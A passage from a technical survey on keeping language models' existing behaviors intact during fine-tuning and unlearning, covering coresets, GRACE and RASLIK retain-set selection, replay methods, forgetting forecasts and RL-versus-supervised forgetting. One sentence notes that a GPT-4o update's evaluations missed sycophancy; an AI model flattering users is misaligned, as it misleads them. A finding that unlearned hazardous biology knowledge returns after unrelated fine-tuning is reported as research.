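C ranks highest because an intervention can change it without changing the others much. For example, an intervention that moves C by 0.1 may move A by −0.025, B by −0.013 and D by 0.052, and C then accounts for 74 percent of the total squared damage. A and B point in almost the same direction, so anything that changes one a lot also changes the other, and neither can account for as much as half of the total.

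If the two draws are A and C, the weighted pair estimates the total squared damage to within 31 percent for every u, so it is a coreset with ε = 0.31. If they are A and B, the estimate can miss 99 percent of the damage. The chance of drawing the same behavior twice is 27 percent, and that leaves one direction unmeasured. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* studies a sampling method that is unlikely to select similar points together.

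### How large the set has to be

For a single fixed intervention, Bachem and colleagues show that S²/(2ε²) · ln(2/δ) draws are enough, where δ is the chance of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 draws for the four-behavior pool, where the developer could list all four behaviors instead, and about 1.8 million draws for 100 features. The bound for covering every intervention in the class replaces the logarithm with d′ + log(1/δ), up to a constant, where d′ measures how complicated the class is.

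Squared linear damage has much better bounds. It is proportional to the squared distance from a behavior's feature vector to the plane through zero perpendicular to u. For such squared distances, Feldman and Langberg cite a proof by Batson, Spielman and Srivastava that some coreset has on the order of d/ε² points, and they give a faster random construction. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 points, ignoring constants, whether the pool holds a million behaviors or a billion. A nearly D-optimal design needs about 630, because it only has to limit how far any single behavior moves, not estimate the total damage accurately.

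Outside this case, sensitivities can be hard to calculate. Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, note that calculating them often means nearly solving the original problem, which the coreset was supposed to make easier. A developer can use upper limits on the sensitivities instead, but loose limits increase S and the number of draws. *Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning* (2025) notes that tight limits can be difficult to find and depend on the model. Under the most cautious limit, any behavior could account for all the damage, and the method becomes uniform sampling.

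*Scalable Learning of Multivariate Distributions via Coresets* (2026) lists linear, logistic, probit and Poisson regression among the statistical models with sensitivity-based coresets. All four are far simpler than a language model. The paper also notes that the random construction always has some chance of failing unless the coreset contains the entire pool.

### What a small average can hide

A coreset estimates average damage, so even an accurate estimate can hide a serious loss. If damage is scored from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (lost), an average of 0.001 over a pool of 1,000 behaviors may mean that one of them is lost.

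Sensitivities limit how much of the damage can fall on a single behavior. By definition, the damage to b is at most σ(b) times the total, and the total is at most the coreset's estimate divided by 1 − ε. With squared linear damage and ten features, the sensitivities add up to ten, so the average in a pool of 1,000 behaviors is 0.01. A behavior with that sensitivity can account for at most 1 percent of the total squared damage, so if the total is 1, the behavior can change by at most 0.1. At most ten behaviors in this pool can have a sensitivity of 1, which means that an edit can damage that behavior and no other. Any coreset made of pool members has to include such a behavior, since otherwise the estimate would be zero when only that behavior broke. The developer can then find the loss by checking each result as well as the average. But a behavior with a sensitivity of 0.5 may be missing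 from the coreset and still account for half of the damage.

These upper bounds hold only for the stated class of interventions. An intervention that disturbs D but doesn't affect A or C falls outside that class, and the damage measured on the weighted pair of A and C would be zero. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviors outside the pool, whereas the D-optimal and covering-radius bounds extend to new behaviors with suitable feature vectors.

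### Losses with no small coreset

Many preservation penalties use cross-entropy instead of squared change. For a choice between two answers, such as refusing and complying, cross-entropy with linear features is the logistic loss ln(1 + eᶻ), where z measures how strongly the model favors the wrong answer. The loss is almost zero when the model strongly favors the right answer and grows roughly in proportion to z when it strongly favors the wrong one.

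Munteanu and colleagues prove that some pools of n points have no logistic-regression coreset with fewer than about n/log n points, even when the points lie in a plane. For a pool of a million behaviors, that bound is tens of thousands of points, ignoring constants. If damage is instead the square of a linear function, the total sensitivity in a plane is 2, however large the pool.

Their proof treats the coreset as a message. Alice has a string of n zeros and ones. For each 1, she places a point at the matching position on an arc of a circle, and all her points belong to one class. She sends Bob a coreset of them. To find the digit at position i, Bob adds a point of the other class just inside the arc at that position. If Alice has a point there, no straight line separates the two classes, and the loss is at least ln 2. If she doesn't, a line can separate Bob's point from hers, and the loss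 can get arbitrarily close to zero. A coreset that preserves the loss to within any finite factor would let Bob distinguish these cases and so read any digit. A single message that allows this must contain on the order of n bits. Each point takes about log n bits to describe, which gives the minimum of n/log n points. A version of the proof also rules out coresets that allow a fixed additive error.

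The arc is hard to summarize because a line can separate any single point from all the others. For behaviors, this means a small change in a linear rule can flip one answer while nearby answers stay correct. Safety training that draws a sharp boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer could have this effect.

Munteanu and colleagues also define a number, μ, that measures how hard a pool is to compress. It is the largest ratio, over all linear models, of the sum of the positive z (wrong answers) to the sum of the sizes of the negative z (right answers). When μ is small, they can build a coreset whose size grows roughly with μ√n, or with a power of log n if they repeat the procedure. They sample some examples uniformly at random and others in proportion to the square root of the leverage score. They use the square root because the loss grows linearly rather than quadratically.

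When a linear model gets every answer in the pool right, μ is infinite, because reversing the signs of its weights makes every answer wrong. This is the normal case for a preservation set. If the recorded answers are the original model's own preferred answers, that model gets them all right by construction. A KL penalty avoids the problem for small interventions, because the divergence then grows roughly with the square of the change and leverage scores apply.

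*A Coreset Learning Reality Check* (2023) reports an earlier result that strong enough regularization, meaning a penalty on large weights, limits the sensitivities of logistic regression for every dataset. Uniform sampling is then nearly optimal. A developer who allows only small changes to a model's weights might benefit in the same way, though nobody seems to have proved this for language models.

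Researchers disagree about how much careful sampling helps in practice. Munteanu and colleagues' method was more accurate than uniform sampling on all three datasets they tested, which had 350,000 to 581,012 records. The difference was largest on records of network intrusions, where they estimated μ at 35, compared with about 2 and 4 for the other two datasets. *Coresets for Classification* (2021), which gives smaller coresets under the same μ, also found that a method related to leverage sampling often did far better than uniform sampling. But *A Coreset Learning Reality Check* found uniform sampling competitive even with very weak regularization. These results may differ because the loss is more concentrated in some datasets than in others, so a developer can't assume that uniform sampling will work well on a pool of model behaviors.

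### How GRACE and RASLIK choose retained examples

In research on language models, "coreset" often just means a small subset that works well. *GRACE*, published in August 2026, uses the word this way for a method that selects both the forget set and the retain set for unlearning. The method starts from a few examples of the unwanted output and a large mixed collection of training data.

The method it tries to improve on is RASLIK, from *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). RASLIK compresses each training example's gradient by taking its inner products with random vectors of +1s and −1s, then scales the result to length one. It puts examples in the forget set if their gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the unwanted output, and in the retain set if they point in nearly the opposite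 direction.

The gradient account of damage gives a reason to doubt that retain set. The retained examples' gradients point away from the gradient of the unwanted output, so the first forgetting step would lower the loss on those examples, which makes them the least in need of protection. Training on them also raises the loss on the unwanted output, which helps the model forget. Liu and colleagues prove that randomness in the compression makes the weight update less variable when examples lie close to the selection threshold. This result concerns the stability of selection and doesn't bound the damage to anything outside the set.

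GRACE uses the same compressed gradients, with 65,536 numbers each. It averages the gradients of the unwanted examples to get a forget direction, g_f. It then selects the training examples whose gradients are most similar to g_f, four times as many as it needs, and narrows them down with orthogonal matching pursuit, which approximates a target vector one example at a time. At each step, the algorithm picks the example whose gradient best matches the part of the target still missing, then recalculates the weights of all the examples chosen so far. For the forget set, the target is g_f, and GRACE allows only non-negative weights.

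To choose the retain set, GRACE discards the whole candidate pool for forgetting and removes the forget direction from every remaining gradient g:

g⊥ = g − (⟨g, g_f⟩ / ‖g_f‖²) · g_f.

It groups the projected gradients into 10 or 20 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. In each cluster, matching pursuit picks 10 examples whose combination approximates the cluster's average gradient. Taking equal numbers from each cluster prevents the most common kinds of data from filling the set.

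No part of this procedure has a coreset guarantee. The projection, clusters and equal allocation are heuristics. Matching pursuit comes closest to having one, because a weighted set of examples that reproduces the average gradient also predicts the average change in loss for any small change to the model's parameters. But the training loss that *GRACE* describes weights the selected examples equally, so it doesn't use the weights that matching pursuit computed.

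Even an exact match to the average gradient would protect only the average loss, in which improvements on some behaviors can offset damage to others. In the four-behavior pool, 0.2 times A plus 0.643 times D equals the average gradient, (0.65, 0.45). If u is (−0.045, 0.065), the losses on A and B fall by 0.045 and 0.034, while those on C and D rise by 0.065 and 0.014. The average change is zero. The weighted change on A and D is also zero, so the matched set doesn't reveal the damage to politeness (C), which is the largest. A strong coreset for squared damage would have detected it.

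Another drawback of projection is that it removes the part of each example's gradient that determines, to first order, how much a step along g_f damages that example. GRACE therefore selects examples to retain without accounting for how vulnerable they are, and it discards the closest neighbors of the forget set before selection begins. This makes the retained examples interfere less with forgetting. GRACE's ablation is consistent with this tradeoff. With one unlearning algorithm, leaving out projection lowered the forgetting score from 0.95 to 0.91 on one dataset and from 0.96 to 0.93 on the other, while retained usefulness rose by 0.01 on both.

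### GRACE's results inside and outside its corpora

The experiments used two collections: about 15,000 general instructions with 100 examples about the Harry Potter books hidden among them, and 20,000 medical instructions with 200 WMDP questions about biological hazards hidden among them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned each collection, then unlearned the hidden material with four algorithms: GradDiff, NPO, RMU and SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no reference model). The retain sets had 100 examples for Harry Potter and 200 for WMDP.

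GRACE was compared with RASLIK and with a method that retained the examples whose embeddings were least similar to the forget set. Utility combined word overlap with the correct answer, the probability of that answer and similarity in meaning. Averaged over the two collections, GRACE had the highest utility in 6 of the 8 combinations of algorithm and model. The largest gain was with GradDiff on Llama, where GRACE scored 0.46, RASLIK 0.30 and the embedding method 0.21. The selection method hardly affected forgetting scores.

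Some of the six wins are tiny. With RMU on Llama, GRACE scored 0.265 and both competitors 0.255. The published standard deviations equal the spread between the two collections, so they don't show how much a score would vary if someone repeated the run. The comparison also had no randomly chosen retain set. Both competitors pick examples unlike the forget set, so beating them doesn't show that GRACE would beat a random sample of the same size.

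The 200 utility questions were new to the models but came from the same collections as the retain sets. An appendix to *GRACE* also gives MMLU scores, which come closer to testing unlisted behavior. The table shows both measures for Llama after it unlearned the WMDP material. Before unlearning, Llama had a utility of 0.68 and an MMLU score of 52.7 percent. Guessing on MMLU gives about 25 percent.

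| Algorithm | Utility, embeddings | Utility, RASLIK | Utility, GRACE | MMLU, embeddings | MMLU, RASLIK | MMLU, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 47.8 | 24.7 | 35.9 |
| NPO | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 54.7 | 24.8 | 54.0 |
| RMU | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 61.5 |

With GradDiff, GRACE preserved far more of the medical material than the other methods, but the model's MMLU score fell to chance. With SimNPO, GRACE and embeddings had almost the same utility, but GRACE scored 12 points lower on MMLU. RMU halved utility but raised MMLU above its starting value, perhaps because it undid some of the earlier training on medical text.

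Across the 16 combinations of two models, two collections and four algorithms, embeddings gave the highest MMLU score in 10 and GRACE in 6. GRACE beat RASLIK in 15 of the 16, so it is the better selector of the two by either measure, but its lead over embeddings mostly disappears outside the collections it selects from. A true coreset could show the same pattern, since a pool of medical instructions contains little of what MMLU tests.

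### Smaller forget sets

Two other lines of work apply the word "coreset" to the forget set. They study how few examples are enough to remove something, and neither gives a 1 ± ε guarantee.

*UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found that unlearning did more damage when the model's internal states for the forget examples varied widely. Its method removes the most unusual tenth of the forget set, using an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags the points that become separated after few splits. On CounterFact, after a fixed amount of training to raise the loss on the forget set, a combined measure of usefulness was 0.350 with the pruned set, 0.211 with a random subset of the same size and 0.182 with the full set. The original model scored 0.433.

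The model also forgot the pruned examples, although it never trained on them: their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.053. Damage spread in the same way to facts that should have stayed. On neighboring questions, the overlap score fell from 0.820 to 0.190, a loss of more than three-quarters, though the full forget set lowered it further, to 0.144. Choosing the forget set carefully can therefore reduce the damage that a preservation set has to prevent, but the preservation set is still needed.

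*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a random 5 percent of the forget set can remove as much knowledge as training on all of it, given more passes over the data. With RMU on the biology part of WMDP, the model got 72.0 percent of the hazardous questions wrong after training on the random 5 percent and 69.5 percent wrong after training on the full set. MMLU accuracy was 58.5 percent before unlearning, 56.7 percent after training on the subset, and 57.5 percent after training on the full set. More elaborate ways of choosing the 5 percent made little difference.

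Pal and colleagues suspect that the forget examples are strongly correlated, and they found that keywords taken from the examples produced most of the effect. A pool of near-duplicates is easy to summarize because each example has low sensitivity. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a retain set meant to represent everything else the model does, because the behaviors that matter most may have no near-duplicates.

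The small forget sets also had a drawback that did not show up in the standard scores. Pal and colleagues trained some of the unlearned models further on 600 grade-school math problems unrelated to biology. Models that had unlearned from a small subset recovered more of the hazardous knowledge, and recovered it faster.

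## Can developers predict which behaviors an intervention will break?

D-optimal, space-filling and coreset designs select a preservation set that covers the candidate pool well, regardless of the planned intervention. Developers can instead choose by expected damage, predicting how much the intervention will change each behavior and listing those it would change most.

This can backfire if the developer looks only at the top of the ranking, because the ranking predicts the effects of the intervention without a preservation set, and adding the set changes the intervention. In the four-behavior pool, an intervention with u = (0.2, 0.02) changes A by 0.2, B by 0.182, D by 0.154 and C by 0.02. A developer who can list only two behaviors would choose A and B, the two kinds of arithmetic problem. Once both are held to a tolerance of 0.01, training has to find a different intervention, and u =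 (−0.01, 0.19) passes while changing C, the polite tone, by 0.19.

### Replaying what a trial step would damage

The best-known method of this kind comes from continual learning, in which a model learns from a stream of data and keeps a small memory of old examples to replay. Most replay methods pick these examples at random. In *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) point out that training on new data leaves the model's performance on some old examples unchanged and improves it on others, so replaying those examples is wasteful.

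Their method, MIR, first takes a trial training step on the new data, which moves the weights from θ to θ′. It then scores each stored example x, with recorded answer y, by the rise in its loss:

s(x) = ℓ(θ′; x, y) − ℓ(θ; x, y).

MIR discards the trial step and trains from θ on the new data and the highest-scoring old examples. In the main experiments, it scored 50 stored examples drawn at random and replayed 10 of them. The random draw saves computation and makes it less likely that the 10 are nearly identical.

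On MNIST's handwritten digits, learned two at a time with 50 stored images per digit, MIR reached a final accuracy of 87.6 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for random replay. It also reduced forgetting, the average loss of accuracy on earlier digits, from 15.0 to 7.0 points. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, forgetting fell from 23.3 to 17.4 points with 100 stored images per class but hardly changed with 20, perhaps because the smaller memory did not contain the examples most at risk. The retrieved images tended to look like the new ones but belong to another class, such as 4s and 7s when the model was learning 9s.

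*On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams* (2022) applies MIR to language models by fine-tuning a temporary copy on a batch of errors. It also tries a variant that replays the examples with the highest loss after the trial, even if the trial didn't cause that loss. In a preservation set, this variant would waste places on questions the model could never answer. NADS, described earlier, replaces the single trial step with a complete unprotected run, which takes more compute but catches changes that don't appear after the first step.

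### Forecasts learned from past corrections

A trial run reveals damage only in the examples the developer tests afterward, and testing a large pool after every update takes a lot of compute. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, trained a separate model to predict the damage instead. They corrected errors one at a time in three language models of 0.4 to 3 billion parameters and recorded which of 3,600 older examples, 100 from each of 36 tasks, the model then got wrong.

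An edit can break a behavior on an unrelated subject. In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about public relations made it wrongly decide that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. On the public relations question, the correction lowered the logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) of "duplicates" and "not" by 3.78 and 3.38, though neither word had any chance of being the answer. About a tenth of that shift carried over to the weight-loss example, where "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26. "Duplicates" had been ahead by only 0.07, so "not" overtook it. Comparing subject matter would not have flagged this example, but checking for thin margins might have.

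Jin and Ren's best forecaster learns a vector for each example and multiplies the corrected example's vector by the older example's. It adds a term for how often past corrections broke the older example. Jin and Ren then corrected a series of errors, replaying a few older examples at regular intervals. They trained the model to match its original outputs on these examples, which served as a preservation set. The table shows how much of its original accuracy on the older examples the model had lost by the end, as a percentage. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

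| Examples replayed | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.27 | 5.46 | 3.30 | 4.38 |
| Random | 5.77 | 3.27 | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| Chosen by MIR | 5.02 | 2.66 | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Coreset (OCS) | 3.57 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Most often broken before | 4.65 | 1.49 | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| Forecast to break | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
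| Actually broken | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Forecasting did best in every column, excluding the method in the last row, which requires testing the whole pool after each correction. Its lead over the coreset method and the simple count is at most a few examples in the third column but large in the others. MIR barely improved on random replay. Jin and Ren suspect this is because MIR searches only a small random part of the pool, and a correction breaks just 1 to 10 percent of examples. The coreset method beat random replay in all four columns, so choosing examples without a forecast can also help.

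The table shows damage on the same pool that supplied the replayed examples. Jin and Ren report the same trends on held-out examples from the same 36 tasks, which is better evidence but doesn't cover other kinds of behavior.

The forecaster was much less accurate when the corrections came from new kinds of task. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predicted breakages that were right with the share of broken examples it predicted, fell from 75 to 50 on BART0. Without the term for past breakage, it scored 35, below the 46 from a simple count of past breakage. So most of the forecaster's skill on new kinds of task came from information about which examples tend to break whatever the correction.

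### Forgetting after 85 tasks

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, measured how much of the damage is general fragility and how much depends on the intervention. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two open models with published training data, on each of 85 tasks, starting from the original model every time. After each task, they recorded the increase in the model's loss on about 140,000 passages from its pretraining data. These measurements form a matrix with one row per task and one column per passage, where entry zᵢⱼ is the increase in loss on passage j after fine-tuning on task i.

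They then approximated the matrix by

zᵢⱼ ≈ αᵢ₁βⱼ₁ + αᵢ₂βⱼ₂ + … + αᵢᵣβⱼᵣ,

where r is the rank. At rank 1, each task has one number for its severity and each passage has one for its fragility, so every task damages the passages in the same order. Higher ranks allow some passages to suffer more from particular tasks. For example, learning to summarize did relatively little harm to OLMo-7B's predictions of Stack Overflow pages, while learning certain paraphrasing tasks did more.

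The formula explained more than half of the variance at rank 1 and more than 69 percent at rank 3. These figures measure how well it fits damage already recorded, so they don't show how well it predicts the damage from a new task.

Damage was less regular in newer and more capable models. On a common set of 19 tasks, a rank-3 approximation explained over 88 percent of the variance for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75 percent for OLMo-7B and about 65 percent for OLMo2. Within a family, damage to larger models was about as regular as damage to smaller ones, or less regular. In an experiment with rotated digits, a rank-1 approximation explained over 80 percent of the variance when the new rotations lay outside the range that a small network had already learned, but only about 50 percent when they overlapped with it. This suggests that when a model already knows something about most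 new tasks, each of them may damage it in more specific ways.

That is discouraging for developers of current models, which are far more capable than the models in the study. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the tests of prediction used models of at most 7 billion. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* measures forgetting more broadly but doesn't try to predict it. For models that already follow instructions, it found little forgetting after further training on small amounts of data and mixed effects with larger amounts, so the effects of small updates may be a poor predictor of the effects of a large one.

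### Filling in the matrix from 30 measurements

Jin and Ren predicted the damage from a new task by treating the task as a new row with most of its entries missing, much as online shops do when they recommend products to a customer who has rated only a few. The developer fine-tunes on the new task, fully or for just a few steps, and measures the damage to 30 randomly chosen passages. Every passage's β values are known from earlier tasks, so the 30 measurements are enough to estimate the new task's few α values. The formula then predicts the damage to the other passages. Another version finds the earlier tasks that did similar damage to the 30 passages and averages their rows.

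The clearest test used OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, with a separate pool of 10,718 examples. Matrix completion predicted which correct answers would become wrong with an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. On tasks from unfamiliar sources, its F1 was 43.6.

Much of this success may again come from general fragility. On OLMo-7B, raising the rank from 1 to 5 reduced the typical prediction error by about 2 percent, from 7.31 to 7.14, and by about 5 percent on unfamiliar tasks. A fixed list of fragile passages would therefore have worked nearly as well as a prediction tailored to each task. Such a list is easy to reuse, but it would miss damage specific to one intervention, the kind developers are least likely to anticipate.

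Jin and Ren also tested whether the predictions help reduce forgetting. They fine-tuned each model again, replaying eight older examples every 32 steps, or about 250 over 1,000 steps, and favoring those with high predicted damage. They then measured the loss on 10,000 other examples that no method could replay. Choosing examples by predicted damage led to significantly less forgetting than choosing them at random in four of five settings. Jin and Ren show the size of the gain only in a chart, and they found no significant gain on downstream tasks. MIR again did no better than random replay.

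This is one of the few results in which a selected set protected examples outside it better than a random set did. But it concerns average loss on the same kind of data, so the model could still get much worse on an individual passage. The replay also changed the pattern of damage, as in the example with A and B. The damage to OLMo-7B's performance across held-out passages had a correlation of 0.94 between two unprotected runs that differed only in their random seed, but 0.81 between an unprotected run and one with targeted replay. The prediction remained useful after the developer acted on it, but it was less accurate.

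### What the weak correlations imply

Matrix completion doesn't use the text of an example. To test whether the text or the gradients would have helped, Jin and Ren compared the damage in OLMo-1B with four measures of similarity between the task and the passage. The correlations were −0.05 for shared words, 0.02 for the model's own representations of the text, 0.06 for the task's and passage's gradients, and −0.003 for the passage's gradient and the actual weight change. On OLMo-7B, the correlation for text similarity reached 0.22, while those for the gradient measures stayed below 0.1.

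These figures are evidence against choosing reference examples for their similarity to the intervention. Suppose similarity and damage both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1. Damage to the 1 percent of passages most similar to the task would be only about 0.27 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.7 if the correlation were perfect. Jin and Ren also tried replaying passages from OLMo-1B's pretraining data in proportion to the match between gradients, and forgetting was no lower than with random replay.

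Space-filling designs depend instead on whether two behaviors close to *each other* suffer similar damage. If every task damaged Stack Overflow pages more than other text, similarity to the task would not predict damage, but damage to one Stack Overflow page would be a good predictor of damage to another. A predictor that used text embeddings and was trained on past damage reached an F1 of 55.5 on OLMo-7B-Instruct, close to the 58.2 for matrix completion, and combining the two methods raised the score to 59.4. Embeddings evidently contain information about damage that plain distance from the task doesn't capture.

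The correlation of −0.003 is more troubling for D-optimal sets built from compressed gradients, because they rely on the inner product of gradient and weight change to predict damage, and Jin and Ren computed almost exactly this quantity. The prediction may have failed because the gradients came from the original model and the damage was measured 1,000 steps later. Pretraining may also have left the gradients for its own data so small that curvature mattered more than slope. Compression adds noise too. If it reduced each gradient to 10,000 random combinations, the typical error in an inner product would be about 1 percent of the product of the two lengths, which could far exceed the true value when two gradients are nearly orthogonal.

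None of this tests a whole preservation set. A correlation across single examples can't show whether a well-spread set would detect damage that a random set misses, and the experiment didn't include GRACE or any D-optimal set.

The β values from the low-rank result may be better features for such a set. Each passage has three, and damage is roughly linear in them by construction. An optimal design would need at most six passages, and its bound with zero tolerance would be e(1 + √3), or about 2.7e, where e is the largest error of the linear fit. But the fit leaves 31 percent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is 0.56 standard deviations of the damage, and e is at least that large. The bound is therefore at least 1.5 standard deviations, and probably far more with 140,000 passages. The same features might be more useful for choosing which 30 passages to measure after a trial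 run, since Jin and Ren chose theirs at random.

### Erasing concepts from image models

Researchers who work on image generators have built the search for damage into the intervention. Concept erasure is unlearning for diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) describes the usual approach as minimizing

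‖ε(θ; c) − ε(θ₀; n)‖²,

where ε is the model's output at each step, c is the concept to erase and n is a neutral prompt such as "a photo". The new model should respond to "nudity" as the old one responded to "a photo".

Preserving every other concept would be impractical, so earlier methods penalized changes only to the model's output for a neutral prompt. But erasing "nudity" also worsened images of "woman" and "person", which a neutral prompt does little to protect. Adversarial preservation instead applies the penalty to the concepts in a pool that the erasure damages most. It keeps searching for these concepts during training, so unlike a list drawn up in advance, it can respond when protecting one concept shifts the damage to another.

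Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped how erasing one concept affects others and found that the effects were confined to a local region of related concepts. Their method uses this map to choose a replacement for each erased concept, instead of using the same neutral prompt for all of them, and it preserved unrelated concepts significantly better than earlier methods. *AEGIS* (2026) corrects for conflicts between the gradients for erasing and retaining, but still leaves the model less useful overall than the original.

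Local damage and the weak correlations in language models seem to conflict, but this may be because the interventions differ. Removing one concept or event changes a narrow piece of knowledge, and in Peleg and colleagues' unlearning experiments, too, the closest facts were damaged most. Jin and Ren's tasks taught a general skill, such as summarizing, whose side effects have no obvious center. Closeness to the target is probably a better guide for erasure and unlearning than for broad fine-tuning.

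### Behaviors with no record

A serious objection to all these methods is that they rank only behaviors someone has already put in the pool. Matrix completion can't score a passage that has no column in the matrix. In both of their studies, Jin and Ren tested their predictions on new interventions but always for the same older examples, so neither study shows how well a forecaster would do on a behavior with no data from earlier interventions. OpenAI's evaluations before the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, and ranking them would not have added a test for it.

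A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the models from earlier interventions. To add a behavior to a rank-3 matrix, the developer tests it on the original model and at least three of the altered ones, preferably more, and solves for its three β values. This takes minutes for a new prompt, but someone still has to think of the prompt. The method also assumes that the old interventions resemble the new one. Jin and Ren studied only supervised fine-tuning, so their matrices are weak evidence of how reinforcement learning or unlearning would behave.

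Another approach is to generate the vulnerable inputs. Aljundi and colleagues did this with a second version of MIR that has no stored examples. It searches the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which the current classifier and its trial update disagree most, measured by KL divergence. Replaying these pictures gave 82.1 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 79.3 percent for randomly generated ones, but they found that generative replay was not yet workable on CIFAR-10's photographs. The search also needs a penalty on pictures the old classifier was unsure about. In a separate comparison, removing that penalty cut accuracy from 83.0 to 78.3 percent, below the 80.0 percent for random pictures, presumably because many of the most damaged inputs were blurs rather than digits. A search over prompts for a language model would face the same problem, since the prompts whose answers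 change most may be ones no user would type.

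## Can a model be changed safely without a preservation set?

No pool of examples covers everything a model does, so some researchers try to limit change everywhere instead of only on chosen behaviors. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) adds that, in unlearning, training on a retain set biases the model toward that set's subject matter.

A developer can keep the training close to the model's own outputs, average the old and new weights, or leave the weights alone and filter requests. None of these methods requires a list of reference behaviors, but each involves another choice that determines which behaviors survive.

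### Training on the model's own outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote. In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training by teaching a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They tried dozens of settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including MMLU, instruction following and programming. As the new skill improved, scores on these tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised training, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

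The source of the training answers might affect how far a model moves from the original. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.5, another correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. If training keeps the model's own correct answers and discards the wrong one, A rises to 0.83 and B to 0.17. The KL divergence of the new model from the original is 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the model instead learns to always answer B from a supervised dataset that contains only B, the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-right model closest to the original.

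Their experiments also support this explanation. A simple method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that trained on good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised training on MMLU questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 points, while training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, left it unchanged. The other tasks included two safety datasets, which have little in common with MMLU, but the unchanged average could hide a loss on either one.

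Supervised training can get much of this benefit if the model generates new examples at the start of each pass through the data. Generating them only once, from the original model, was not enough. Xie and colleagues greatly reduced the safety tax by using rewritten safety examples, which also moved the training data closer to the model's own outputs.

### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

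Shenfeld and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the edited model's divergence from the original on the *new* task predicts how much it forgets elsewhere. If so, a developer could estimate the forgetting without testing any old behavior.

Their best evidence comes from a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. Across hundreds of runs of supervised and reinforcement learning, the divergence on the digits explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on how they measured it. The network forgot even less under supervised training on the correct labels closest to its original outputs than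 it did under reinforcement learning.

In language models, the divergence explained 71 percent of the variance in forgetting, but later studies found weaker or less consistent links. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship does not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation was based on only six runs. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship when deriving how much extra forgetting a poorly matched teacher model causes, so its result depends on the relationship holding.

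There is a good reason to expect exceptions. Measuring divergence on the new task makes the new prompts the reference inputs, and a weight change that barely affects them can still affect something else. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the measure works only when the old and new tasks are similar enough. They prove a bound that uses the old task instead:

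loss of average reward ≤ B · √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.07, but a divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.71. To measure D, a developer needs examples of the old task, which amount to a preservation set.

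Luo and colleagues also found substantial forgetting under reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. Its average score on 11 other tests fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and to 44.9 with supervised training. They argue that earlier studies often used old or narrow tasks, which made forgetting look milder.

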